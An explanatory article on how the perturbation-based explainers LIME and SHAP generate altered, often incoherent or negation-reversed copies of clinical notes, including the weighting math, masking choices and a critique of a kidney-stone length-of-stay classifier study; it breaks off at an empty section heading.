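# Off-manifold perturbations and confident predictions: when LIME and SHAP mislead about clinical text

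## What is a perturbation-based explanation of a clinical text classifier?

A clinical text classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a medical document, such as a discharge summary, and returns a probability for each of a few fixed outcomes. A perturbation-based explanation is meant to show which words in the document produced a given probability. Perturbation-based methods, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known, delete or mask some of the words, run the model again on what remains, and repeat this many times. Words whose removal changes the output a lot get high scores. No clinician would write many of these altered texts, and researchers disagree about whether scores computed from them can explain a prediction about a real patient.

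### The classifier and its input

Clinical text classifiers predict various outcomes. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, trained a model on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether each patient stayed in hospital longer than the group's median. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, showed clinicians a model that uses an intensive care admission note to predict the risk that the patient will die in hospital. Other classifiers assign diagnosis codes. They all work in much the same way. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neural network turns the tokens into numbers and combines them to produce a set of probabilities that sum to one. The model's confidence in an outcome, such as a long stay, is the probability it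 assigns to that outcome.

Much of what researchers know about the structure of discharge summaries comes from MIMIC-IV-Note, a large collection of de-identified hospital documents. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) identified 24 sections in the collection's 331,793 discharge summaries, including allergies, physical examination and discharge instructions, in a fairly consistent order. The section for test results can hold one line about a negative culture or several pages of unfiltered laboratory output. Redaction left runs of underscores in the text and sometimes removed clinical terms and parts of section headings along with the names.

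Length also varies. The summaries in the kidney-stone study ran from hundreds of tokens to more than a thousand. Miok and colleagues truncated them to 1,024 tokens, so the model received no text beyond that limit.

The wording of clinical notes also causes problems. In *A Hybrid Framework with Large Language Models for Rare Disease Phenotyping*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2024) searched notes for rare diseases with a dictionary-based tool. The tool matched the abbreviations PNA (pneumonia) and SAR (subacute rehabilitation) to the names of rare diseases, and it flagged diseases that the clinician had mentioned only to rule them out. Such negations are common in clinical notes because clinicians record what they looked for and did not find. *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* (2026), a review of 101 studies, gives the example "patient denies memory loss", which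 would mean that the patient has memory loss if "denies" were removed. The review also lists misspellings and nonstandard language among the difficulties.

### Why anyone wants scores for words

A probability alone gives a doctor little information. Hou and Wang want explanations that help clinicians understand a prediction and use it in their own decisions, and Miok and colleagues add that explanations let people check a model's reliability and look for bias. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, also give a legal reason for explanations, citing the European Union's data protection regulation and AI Act, which both call for transparency about automated decisions.

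Developers can use these explanations to check what a model relies on. Suppose a mortality model predicts high risk whenever a note contains the heading of a palliative-care template. It would do well in testing, but its predictions would only reflect what doctors had already decided. A list of influential words with that heading at the top would reveal this problem, while the predicted probability alone would not. Each word in the list has a score, called an attribution, which is meant to express how much the word contributed to one particular prediction.

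An invented note makes the procedure concrete:

> Patient admitted with fever and flank pain. CT shows obstructing kidney stone. No sepsis. Plan ureteral stent and antibiotics. Vitals stable.

Suppose a length-of-stay classifier gives this note a 0.80 probability of a long stay, and the probability falls to 0.65 when we delete "stent". The drop of 0.15 is a crude attribution for that word. But deleting one word at a time can understate the importance of words that carry similar information. If we delete only "fever", "antibiotics" still suggests an infection, so the output may hardly change. The same can happen if we delete only "antibiotics". Both words then look unimportant, even though the model depends on having at least one of them. To catch such cases, an explainer has to remove words in combination. The note's 21 words can be kept or dropped in just over two million ways.

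### LIME and SHAP

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes many altered copies of one note by dropping words at random, runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability. It then fits a simple linear model, the surrogate, which estimates the classifier's output only from which words are present. The fit gives more weight to copies that keep more of the original note. The surrogate's coefficients are the attributions (Knab, Marton and colleagues, *Which LIME should I trust?*, 2025). A coefficient of +0.12 for "stent" would mean that, in the surrogate, keeping the word raises the probability of a long stay by 0.12. LIME can do this without access to the classifier's internals, as long as it can query the classifier many times. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) attributes much of the method's popularity to this. *Global explainability of a deep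 abstaining classifier* (2025) applied LIME to pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. The default of 5,000 altered copies gave explanations that changed from run to run, and stable ones took about 50,000 copies per report.

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, applies an idea from game theory. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced it in 2017, treated the parts of an input as players who together earn a payoff, which is the model's output. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing that payoff fairly. It gives each player the average of what that player adds on joining, taken over every order in which the players could enter. For "stent", this means comparing the output with and without the word when no other word is present, when only "fever" is present, when "fever" and "stone" are present, and so on. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) explains that the resulting scores add up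 exactly to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline prediction. If the baseline is 0.50 and the note gets 0.80, the 21 scores sum to 0.30. A full discharge summary has too many combinations to compute, so the software uses a sample or an approximation. A text classifier accepts only text and has no input that means "the rest is unknown", so the software usually deletes the absent words or replaces them with a placeholder.

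Gradient methods compute how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each word. Attention methods display the weights with which the network combines information from different words. In their basic forms, both use only the original note, but they require access to the model's internals. Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues also caution in *Explainability in Practice* (2025) that attention weights can highlight neutral words such as "the" over the ones that matter.

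*Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 study with cardiovascular professionals, names LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM (a technique for images) as the explanation methods that healthcare researchers apply most often, and attributes this more to popularity than to any systematic comparison. It is less clear how common LIME and SHAP are for text. *From Explainability to Action* (2025) describes them as the standard tools for analysing deep models in mental health screening research, which works largely with language. But *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 review of 62 studies, found that SHAP and LIME dominated on structured data, such as tables of laboratory values, while attention was the most common choice for text. *From admission to discharge*, a 2024 review of clinical language processing, found that only 21 papers, or 4 percent, mentioned explainability.

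Researchers have used LIME and SHAP on several kinds of clinical text. *Explainable AI-Driven Analysis of Radiology Reports Using Text and Image Data* applied both methods to the wording of radiology reports. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used SHAP on summaries of clinical interviews that screen young people for risk of psychosis. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, a 2026 study of US veterans' notes, used SHAP to score the dimensions of a numerical representation of each note, then traced those dimensions back to words in a second step. LIME and SHAP are well established in research on clinical text, though not universal, but their use in research is weak evidence of how often a doctor on a ward sees their output.

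### Plausible and faithful explanations

A list of word scores is a plausible explanation if it looks reasonable to a human expert, and a faithful one if it reflects what the model does. Mohammadi and colleagues treat the gap between the two as a central problem for explanations of language models. For example, if the mortality model depends on a template heading, a list topped by "sepsis" and "hypotension" would seem plausible to a physician but misrepresent the model. A faithful list would give the heading a high score, which would look absurd to the physician.

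Studies that ask clinicians for their opinion bear mainly on the first of these. The 28 clinical experts whom Fong and colleagues consulted gave SHAP's word-level plots a mean of 2.18 out of 5 for interpretability, against 4.32 for a format that combined a chart of symptoms with a written narrative. Hou and Wang asked 32 practising clinicians which of four kinds of explanation, including LIME, they preferred, and used the answers to recommend when each kind is appropriate. Such judgements can help in designing a screen for a hospital, but they cannot establish faithfulness, because clinicians looking at the finished scores do not see the altered notes from which the software computed them. Fong and colleagues assume that SHAP values capture the model's logic and attribute the trouble to a mismatch with how clinicians reason, but the altered notes give reason to doubt that assumption.

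### What the model receives

Here is one altered version of the invented note, with ten of its 21 words gone:

> Patient with and flank. shows kidney. sepsis. Plan and antibiotics. Vitals.

Most of this is no longer meaningful language. The third fragment reads well, but "No sepsis" has become "sepsis", the opposite of what the doctor wrote. *TT-XAI* (2025) links broken grammar and distorted meaning to LIME and SHAP becoming less reliable as they move from short inputs to long documents.

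The data manifold is the small part of all possible inputs where real data lie. For text, it consists of the word sequences that have a non-negligible chance of occurring as real notes. The altered note above lies outside it, and researchers call such an input off-manifold, or out of distribution. Miok and colleagues list "off-manifold perturbations" among six challenges for explaining clinical classifiers because they are concerned that incoherent text can still produce confident predictions. The boundary is hard to draw in clinical writing because a text can lose a good deal of grammar and still pass for a note. Clinicians write "Vitals stable" every day, though it has no verb, but "Shows kidney" probably would not pass for a note.

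Unless its designers gave it an option to abstain, the classifier still assigns the fragment a probability of a long stay, because its last layer converts any input into probabilities that sum to one. That probability might be 0.50 or 0.90. Good calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, does not help to interpret the number. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the notes to which it gives 0.80 for a long stay come from patients who stayed long, and developers check this on real notes with known outcomes. No patient was ever admitted with the note "shows kidney", so there is no length of stay against which to check the prediction. LIME nevertheless fits its surrogate partly to that number, and SHAP can use it in the average for "stent" by comparing this fragment with the same fragment with "stent" put back.

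## What altered notes do LIME and SHAP show the model?

The fragment that contained "shows kidney" had lost ten of the invented note's 21 words. This is ordinary for LIME, which by default removes at least ten words from more than half of its copies of this note. How often a classifier receives such text, and how much its predictions affect the explanation, depends on how the software chooses words to remove, what it replaces them with and how it weights the results.

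### How LIME makes and weights its copies

Mardaoui and Garreau's *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* describes the default code step by step. LIME first lists the distinct words in the note. The invented note has 20, counting "and" once although it occurs twice. For each altered copy, LIME draws a number s from 1 to 20, each equally likely. It then picks s of the distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. The classifier receives the remaining text and returns a probability of a long stay. By default, LIME repeats this until it has 5,000 texts, including the original note.

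Under the uniform draw, a copy is equally likely to lose any number of words from one to all 20, with an average of 10.5. About 250 of the 5,000 copies lose a single word, and about 250 lose every word, leaving only punctuation for the classifier. If the software instead removed each word with a probability of one half, nearly all copies would lose about half their words.

Next, LIME gives each copy a weight according to its similarity to the original. It measures similarity by the angle between two lists of ones and zeros that record which words are present. Mardaoui and Garreau show that this weight depends only on how many distinct words have gone:

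weight = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2 × 0.25²) )

Here d is the number of distinct words in the note, and 0.25 is the default bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weight falls as words are removed. (The code uses 25 because it multiplies distances by 100.) For the invented note, a copy missing 2 of the 20 words gets a weight of about 0.98. With 10 words missing the weight is 0.50, with 16 missing it is 0.09, and an empty copy gets 0.0003.

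LIME only mildly discounts the copies missing the most words. After weighting, the average copy of this note still lacks 6.2 of its 20 words. For notes with many distinct words, the weighted average levels off at about 30 percent of words missing. Copies that have lost at least half their words carry 21 percent of the total weight, about the same as copies that have lost only one or two.

In the last step, LIME fits the surrogate to the recorded probabilities, with one coefficient per word plus a constant. Errors on high-weight copies count more, and a small penalty discourages very large coefficients. By default, LIME then lists at most ten words, so half the distinct words in even this short note would not appear.

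The tutorial for ELI5's *TextExplainer*, another implementation of LIME, prints an altered text. In the original, a former patient describes having kidney stones, though in a newsgroup message rather than a clinical note. The altered version begins "As my kidney , isn' any can" and ends in stray commas and full stops.

The classifier in that tutorial works from counts of words and word pairs, so much of the damage to the text is harmless to it. For a classifier that counts only single words, deleting "stent" sets one count to zero, and the result differs little from the counts for a shorter document. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes LIME's treatment of text this way. But a neural network that uses word order receives the broken sentence. LIME's documentation advises users to switch off the default "bag of words" option if their classifier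 uses word order, as modern clinical classifiers do. With the option off, LIME treats each occurrence of a word separately and replaces removed words with the string UNKWORDZ.

Other packages use the name LIME for somewhat different procedures. The ferret toolkit for neural language models switches the option off and by default replaces each removed word with the model's mask token. Interpreto makes only 100 copies by default and perturbs with probability 0.5. If it perturbs each word independently, only about one copy in 5,000 of a 20-word note would keep at least 18 of its words, compared with one in ten in the original LIME. Without the package name and settings, readers of a paper that reports "LIME explanations" can't tell what kind of text the model received.

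### Broken notes and reversed notes

Some altered notes are incoherent. Others read perfectly well but describe a different patient.

Suppose LIME deletes only "No" from the invented note. The copy then includes "CT shows obstructing kidney stone. sepsis. Plan ureteral stent and antibiotics". Apart from the lowercase "s", a clinician could have written that, and it lies on or near the data manifold. The classifier's prediction may be sound for a patient with an infected, obstructed kidney, which is an emergency, but the original note describes a patient without sepsis. LIME gives this copy a weight of 0.995, close to the maximum, because the weight depends on how many words are missing, not on what they mean.

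Among 5,000 copies, about a dozen are expected to match this one exactly. Many more keep "sepsis" and lose "No", whatever else they lose. For a note with d distinct words, the share of such copies is (d + 1)/(6d), or 17.5 percent for the invented note. Weighting does not reduce their share, since they carry about 18 percent of the total weight.

The effect on the score for "sepsis" is larger because that score compares copies that contain the word with copies that don't. Among the copies that contain "sepsis", 37 percent have lost "No", or 27 percent by weight. The coefficient for "sepsis" therefore mixes the model's response to a patient without sepsis with its response to a patient who has it. A positive coefficient might mean that the model wrongly treats "No sepsis" as a danger sign, or that the model handles negation properly and LIME has removed the negation from a quarter of the relevant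 evidence. A doctor cannot tell which from the word list.

The default setting makes this worse in real notes because it treats all occurrences of a word as one feature and deletes them together. A discharge summary may use "no" or "denies" a dozen times, for fever, chest pain, allergies and so on. If "no" is deleted, the altered note says that the patient has everything the doctor had ruled out with that word.

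Reversed notes and incoherent notes need different remedies. Better grammar would not fix the reversed note, which is already grammatical. When a note is incoherent, the model's answer may not mean anything. Most copies in the middle of LIME's range are incoherent, and many are also reversed. The eleven-word fragment, for example, had lost its "No" as well as its syntax.

### Kernel SHAP and notes of one word

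Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any classifier, also fits a weighted linear model to the classifier's answers. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are a heuristic choice, and they derive the weights that make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. A copy that keeps k of d words gets the weight

(d − 1) / ( C(d, k) × k × (d − k) )

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from d. There are exactly C(d, k) copies of that size, so together they weigh (d − 1)/(k(d − k)). That total is the same for k and for d − k. All the notes with one word left count for as much as all the notes with one word missing.

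This symmetry follows from the definition of the Shapley value. Across all the orders in which the words could be added, "stent" comes first as often as it comes last. Its effect when added to an empty note therefore counts as much as its effect when it completes the note. Half of the score comes from comparisons in which fewer than half of the other words are present.

The table shows how the total weight divides for a 20-word text. SHAP works by position, so it would count the two "and"s separately, but one more word changes little. For Kernel SHAP, the table leaves out the empty and complete notes, which the method handles differently.

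| Words missing, of 20 | Share of LIME's weight | Share of Kernel SHAP's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 49% | 36% |
| 6 to 10 | 35% | 15% |
| 11 to 15 | 14% | 16% |
| 16 or more | 2% | 33% |

LIME gives almost no weight to notes with four words or fewer, whereas Kernel SHAP gives them a third of its weight. *RelShap*, a 2026 paper on making Shapley explanations respect relations between features, also describes the SHAP kernel as concentrating weight on very small and very large sets of features. The choice of weights affects the scores. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the Shapley weights with LIME's and found that the two divide non-linear effects among features quite differently. The dependence of "sepsis" on "No" is one such effect.

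LIME gives the empty note a weight close to zero. Kernel SHAP gives both the empty note and the complete note infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on those two inputs. The classifier's output for the empty note therefore becomes the baseline for the SHAP scores. If a length-of-stay model predicts 0.80 for the invented note and 0.70 for the empty note, the invented note's 21 scores sum to 0.10. If the model predicts 0.30 for the empty note instead, they sum to 0.50.

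A long text has too many possible copies to run them all, so the software samples. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024) describes how the popular SHAP library for Python does this. The paper's experiments use tables, but the sampling depends only on the number of features. If the budget, meaning the number of copies to run, is large enough, the library first includes every copy that keeps only one word and every copy that drops only one. It then moves on to copies that keep or drop two words, and so on. For a 20-word text, a budget of about 135 copies is enough to include the whole first group. When the budget no longer covers a whole group, the library draws copies at random from the remaining sizes, and for nearly all of them it also adds the copy that keeps exactly the words the drawn one dropped.

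In the outermost layer, the classifier has to give a probability of a long stay for "sepsis" alone, for "stone" alone and for "with" alone. A note containing only "with" is about as far from the data manifold as English text can get. A few one-word texts, such as "Stable" in a nursing entry, could pass for something a clinician wrote, but none could pass for a discharge summary.

### What stands in for a missing word

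Some explainers leave no gap where a word was, and others fill the gap. Replacing a word with a placeholder may preserve the syntax, since the other words at least keep their positions, but deleting it does not, as the kidney-stone message shows. Knab and colleagues make the claim for both methods, writing that LIME masks a word or removes it, "thus maintaining syntactic structure while altering semantic content".

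In SHAP, a component called a masker determines how the note is altered. The text masker splits the note with the classifier's tokenizer and replaces the tokens it hides with that tokenizer's mask token, or with an ellipsis if the tokenizer has none. It can also be set to replace a run of hidden tokens with a single mask. Because the masker works on tokens, it can hide part of a word. If a tokenizer splits "ureteral" in two, some altered notes will contain only one of the halves.

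The example removes "shows", "obstructing" and "No" from the note "CT shows obstructing kidney stone. No sepsis." In the table, the box stands for a mask token, and the last two rows are invented examples.

| Replacement rule | Text that the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delete (LIME's default) | CT kidney stone. sepsis. |
| Placeholder string (LIME, bag of words off) | CT UNKWORDZ UNKWORDZ kidney stone. UNKWORDZ sepsis. |
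| One mask per token (ferret, SHAP) | CT ▢ ▢ kidney stone. ▢ sepsis. |
| One mask per gap (SHAP, optional) | CT ▢ kidney stone. ▢ sepsis. |
| Words drawn from other notes | CT daily denies kidney stone. mg sepsis. |
| Plausible substitutes | CT confirms large kidney stone. Possible sepsis. |

Deletion produces a note in which the patient has sepsis. A mask leaves the diagnosis open, since "No", "Severe" and "Possible" would all fit. UNKWORDZ also leaves it open, but no clinical note contains that string. Drawing words from other notes produces real vocabulary in impossible combinations. Only the plausible substitutes produce a text that could be a note, and here they have changed the diagnosis from absent to suspected. The most plausible word will often be the original, in which case the copy tests nothing. Which rule disturbs a classifier least has to be measured, because it can't be judged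 from how the text looks.

Deletion also changes the length of the note. The kidney-stone classifier that Miok and colleagues trained received at most 1,024 tokens. If software cuts a note to that limit after LIME has deleted words, text that was previously past the limit enters the input. The model then receives text that played no part in the original prediction, and the surrogate attributes its effect to the absence of the deleted words. Replacing each removed token with one mask token avoids this because the note stays the same length.

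Each replacement rule also determines the explainer's value function, which gives an output when only some of the words are known. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish several such functions. The explainer can fill in the missing parts from one fixed baseline input. It can also average the model's output over values the missing parts take across the whole dataset, regardless of the known parts, or only over values that fit the known parts. The rows for words from other notes and for plausible substitutes each show a single sample of the inputs used in one of these averages.

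Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the last of the three, the average over everything consistent with the known words. For text, this would mean running the classifier on many complete notes that all contain, say, "fever", "stone" and "sepsis", and averaging the results. Because that is hard to compute, they offer approximations that assume the features are independent and, in the crudest version, that the model is also linear. But words in a sentence depend on one another, and neural networks are nonlinear. According to SHAP's documentation, the text masker returns only a single sample, so the value for "fever, stone, sepsis" is the classifier's output for one string with those three words in it and masks everywhere else. The resulting scores are still Shapley values, but they divide up the model's output on masked strings rather than its average output over complete notes.

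### Hiding whole phrases

Kernel SHAP hides words scattered across the note, whereas the SHAP library's partition explainer hides neighbouring words together. According to SHAP's documentation, the partition explainer works down through a hierarchy of features, which the text masker can supply by clustering the note's tokens. The scores are Owen values, which are related to Shapley values but account for how features are grouped.

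Suppose that the hierarchy first splits the invented note after "stone". The explainer compares the complete note and the fully masked note with two others:

> Patient admitted with fever and flank pain. CT shows obstructing kidney stone. ▢

> ▢ No sepsis. Plan ureteral stent and antibiotics. Vitals stable.

Both altered notes are fluent apart from the mask, and real notes sometimes break off or begin late. The explainer then keeps dividing each half until it reaches single tokens. With a balanced hierarchy, the number of runs needed for an exact calculation grows with the square of the note's length. A 1,024-token note needs on the order of a million runs, which is a lot for one explanation but feasible, unlike 2 to the power of 1,024.

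With a smaller budget, the explainer stops early. According to SHAP's documentation on the *Partition explainer*, it then often leaves the credit on a group without dividing it further, which suits text because a score for a continuous stretch makes sense. If the hierarchy pairs "No" with "sepsis" and the budget runs out before that pair splits, the model never receives "sepsis" without "No" and the two words share one score, which is probably better for a clinical reader.

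According to the documentation, a group's total credit also does not depend on how its members behave when the explainer breaks the correlation between them. This is an advantage over word-by-word deletion, but it depends on how the hierarchy groups the words. A clustering that puts "No" with the previous sentence does not protect "No sepsis" from being split. Related details far apart in a long note, such as a diagnosis on page one and its treatment on page three, will rarely fall in the same small group. Given enough model evaluations, the explainer also reaches single tokens, where its altered notes are as broken as those of other explainers.

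### Long notes and the choice of bandwidth

A discharge summary may contain 400 distinct words. LIME still makes 5,000 altered copies by the same rules, and the average copy loses about 200 words. Only about a dozen copies lose exactly one, so the model never receives the real note with only that word removed for nearly any of the 400 words. The surrogate has to estimate 401 numbers with about 12 model outputs for each, compared with nearly 240 for the invented note. LIME therefore infers the effect of a single word in a long summary almost entirely from texts that are missing many other words too.

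Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients settle near fixed values as the number of copies grows. The number of copies their theorem gives as enough to guarantee this grows with the ninth power of d, the number of distinct words. Going from 20 distinct words to 400 multiplies it by about 500 billion. It also includes a factor of e^(10/ν²), where ν is the bandwidth, and at the default setting that factor alone has 70 digits.

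These figures may be far higher than LIME needs, because the theorem only gives a number of copies that is sufficient. When Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 copies on documents of 29 and 35 distinct words, the coefficients were close to the values their theory predicted. But they tested only a linear model and a small decision tree, and the theorem covers classifiers that take weighted word counts as input. Neither result is strong evidence about how many copies LIME needs to explain a neural network's output on a four-page summary. The best practical evidence is still the study of pathology reports, in which stable explanations required about ten times the default number of copies.

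Using more copies reduces random variation but does not correct for a badly chosen bandwidth. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, with the same document and classifier throughout, the coefficient for the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, which includes the default of 0.25. The documentation on ELI5's *LIME* warns more generally that a neighbourhood of a different size can produce the opposite explanation.

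The weight formula may explain how this happens. A copy with half its words missing has a weight of 0.50 at a bandwidth of 0.25, but only 0.014 at 0.1. The surrogate is therefore fitted mostly to nearly complete notes at the narrower bandwidth, while fragments also influence it at the wider one. If "stent" raises the predicted risk of a long stay in an almost intact note but lowers it among scattered words, where the context that made it a sign of risk is missing, the sign of its coefficient will depend on which group of copies has more influence on the fit.

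A narrower bandwidth keeps the fit closer to real notes. At 0.1, the weighted average copy of a long note lacks about 14 percent of its words, compared with 30 percent at the default. But most of the 5,000 queries then get almost no weight, so the coefficients become noisier, and the number of copies the theorem requires becomes too large to be practically meaningful. Even then, a summary with 14 percent of its words missing at random is not a note that anyone would write. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, so two hospitals could run the same classifier on the same note with different bandwidths and get opposite signs for the same word without either making a mistake.

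## What has been found when such explainers are run on clinical notes?

The settings of LIME and SHAP determine which altered notes a classifier receives, but finding out how it responds requires running a trained classifier on them. Miok and colleagues did this with LIME on hospital discharge summaries and found that the classifier still made confident predictions for some badly broken notes. Their experiment is small and lacks several controls, but it tests the objection on a clinical classifier more directly than any other study discussed here.

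### The kidney-stone classifier

Miok and colleagues took their 467 summaries from MIMIC-IV, the hospital database that MIMIC-IV-Note accompanies. They split the summaries at the median length of stay, which gave two classes of about equal size. For the classifier, they took a version of ModernBERT, a neural language model already trained on a large body of text, and trained it further on this task.

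Doctors write a discharge summary when the patient leaves, so the text may reveal how long the stay was, for instance by mentioning "hospital day six". Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, list excluding discharge summaries among the usual precautions against such leaks. The kidney-stone classifier uses these summaries, so it could do well by picking up such clues to the length of stay. An odd-looking word in a LIME explanation may be one of those clues.

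The classifier also received only part of many summaries. *TT-XAI* describes what appears to be the same cohort, with the same number of summaries and the same diagnosis code, and says the summaries often exceed 6,000 tokens. The model's limit was 1,024 tokens, so it would have received about a sixth of a summary that long.

### Deleting the top-ranked words

In their first demonstration, Miok and colleagues used LIME to find the ten most influential words in each of 20 test summaries. They deleted these words one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded the model's confidence in its original prediction after each deletion. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen words.

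Confidence typically fell sharply after the first one or two deletions and changed little after the third or fourth. Random deletions lowered it more gradually. Miok and colleagues conclude that a few words drive each prediction, and that readers shown a list of ten are tempted to find meaning in words that barely matter.

This result partly favours LIME. If its scores were pure noise from incoherent text, deleting its top-ranked words would have had no more effect than deleting random ones. But random deletion is a weak baseline, since most words in a long summary probably have little effect on the prediction, and the deletion test also creates incoherent notes. The plateau is ambiguous too, because the fifth word may not affect the prediction, or it may do so only in combination with words that were already deleted.

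### Function words and underscores

For the second demonstration, Miok and colleagues pooled the top ten words from each of 20 summaries and counted how often each word appeared. The most common included "no", "and", "Your", numbers, and the underscores that redaction leaves in MIMIC notes. After they filtered out function words, symbols and numbers, the list contained words such as "pain", "blood", "ureteral" and "cystoscopy" (an inspection of the bladder with a camera). They attribute the first list to LIME, which they think scores words highly for their frequency or position instead of their meaning.

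I would not blame LIME so quickly.

Counting how many explanations a word appears in favours words that occur in every note. "And" can appear in all 20 explanations, but "cystoscopy" can appear only in those for patients whose notes mention one. LIME also treats a run of underscores as a word, so by default removing that word deletes every such redaction mark from the summary, perhaps dozens at once, while removing "cystoscopy" changes the text in one or two places. The larger edit can easily change the output more.

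The classifier may also depend on these words. "Your" is typical of the patient instructions near the end of a summary, which fall within the first 1,024 tokens only if the summary is short. Shorter summaries probably tend to come from shorter stays. A model could therefore learn to treat "Your" as a sign of an early discharge, and a high score for the word would be faithful to the model even if it looked useless to a urologist. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by adding "Your" to long summaries, or removing it from short ones, and checking whether the prediction changes.

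"No" should not count as an uninformative word in medicine, because filtering it out of the display hides whether the model distinguishes "no sepsis" from "sepsis". Miok and colleagues themselves warn that filtering can discard expressions that only make sense in context. Their second demonstration is good evidence that LIME's word lists look implausible to clinicians, but it doesn't test whether the lists are faithful to the model.

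### Confident predictions on a broken note

The third demonstration bears directly on off-manifold text. Miok and colleagues wrote a short artificial note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease who arrives with chest pain and shortness of breath. Her blood tests suggest damage to the heart muscle, and the plan is to admit her for observation and give her nitroglycerin. They used LIME to make 500 altered copies of the note and recorded the probability of a long stay that the classifier predicted for each.

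Of the 500 copies, 86 (17.2 percent) scored above 0.75. One that scored 0.778 begins "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease" and ends "Labs: CK-. : for nitroglycerin". Some of the 86 kept only ten tokens, and a few of those were almost complete nonsense. Miok and colleagues call this a "fundamental flaw" of perturbation-based methods, which often build examples far from the model's training data.

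The copy that scored 0.778 is ordinary for LIME. The original note has 36 distinct words, counting "65-year-old" as three, as LIME does. The copy keeps 17 of them and loses 19. Under the default sampling, half of all copies lose at least that many. The copy gets a weight of about 0.46, compared with 1 for the intact note and 0.17 for a copy that keeps ten words. These weights assume the default bandwidth, because Miok and colleagues do not state which one they used. The printed text is consistent with LIME's default of deleting every occurrence of a word, since all four occurrences of "and" are gone and both occurrences of "with" remain.

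### How much the 86 copies prove

The most serious gap is that Miok and colleagues do not give the probability for the intact note. Without it, readers cannot tell whether deleting half the words made the model less confident or more. A fall from 0.95 to 0.778 would be substantial and would mean the model responded to the missing words roughly as one would hope, whereas a rise from 0.60 would be alarming.

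The count of 86 has the same problem because it mixes nearly complete copies with fragments. With 36 distinct words, about 83 of 500 copies should lose six words or fewer. If the intact note scored well above 0.75, most of those 83 probably did too, and they could account for most of the 86.

A share of 17.2 percent also doesn't require the classifier to behave strangely. Suppose a classifier gave a probability above 0.75 if and only if four particular words were all present. LIME's sampling would keep all four in about 17.8 percent of copies, or 89 out of 500. Many of those 89 would be gibberish, but with enough copies LIME would still correctly rank the four words highest.

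In another respect, the count may understate the problem, because it includes only confident predictions of a long stay. A copy that scored 0.10, which is a confident prediction of a short stay, would be among the 414 copies left out.

The printed copy also arguably keeps some of its meaning. The grammar is gone, but a doctor could still make out a 65-year-old with diabetes, a chronic disease and pain, and a plan that involves a heart drug. It is plausible that this patient would stay longer than a typical kidney-stone patient. One of the ten-token copies would have been a stronger example.

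The intact note was itself unlike the training data. It mentions no kidney stone and describes what looks like a heart attack, although the training set may include some cardiac admissions, since a patient with a kidney-stone diagnosis can come to hospital for another reason. The note is also only 40 words long, whereas the real summaries run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, with section headings and redaction marks. The model's confidence on the altered copies may therefore have little to do with the deletions, because its predictions may already have been unreliable on the intact note.

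Without knowing the classifier's accuracy and calibration, it is hard to interpret a score of 0.75. A network trained on a few hundred documents can easily be overconfident. If 40 percent of intact summaries scored above 0.75 for a long stay, for example, a rate of 17.2 percent among altered copies would suggest that deleting words lowers the classifier's confidence.

Miok and colleagues' broader claims go beyond their experiment, which used one note and one model. They criticise both LIME and SHAP but ran only LIME, and the one-word notes that Kernel SHAP generates would have been a harsher test. They list instability among LIME's faults but did not run it twice on the same note. They also did not measure the error in any explanation. Their result shows that LIME's fit includes dubious predictions, but not whether the word scores would have been better without them.

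### Controls that would settle the matter

Miok and colleagues could resolve much of the uncertainty by reporting the intact note's probability and plotting the 500 scores against the number of words missing. Scores that moved towards 0.5 as more words were removed would suggest that the model becomes less sure as it loses information, while scores that stayed flat or rose would support their reading.

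Making the same plot for real kidney-stone summaries that the model had not trained on would remove the problem of the artificial note. The plot would need to cover many summaries and be reported with the model's accuracy and calibration on intact ones. Those estimates would still be rough. If a fifth of the 467 summaries were held out for testing, an accuracy of 70 percent would have a margin of error of about nine points either way.

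An empty text or a random string of words from other notes should contain no usable evidence. If the classifier gives these inputs a probability of 0.75 as well, its confidence on LIME's fragments reflects a general tendency of the model and has little to do with which words were kept. Training the classifier several times from different random starting points would show whether this tendency comes from the task or from a single training run.

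None of this would show that an explanation is wrong, because that requires a case where researchers know the right answer. They could insert a made-up ward code into most of the long-stay training notes, confirm on intact notes that the model depends on it, and check where LIME ranks it. If LIME ranked the code first when fitted to nearly complete copies of a note, but no longer ranked it highly when fragments were included, the fragments would have caused the error.

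### Masking words in other clinical classifiers

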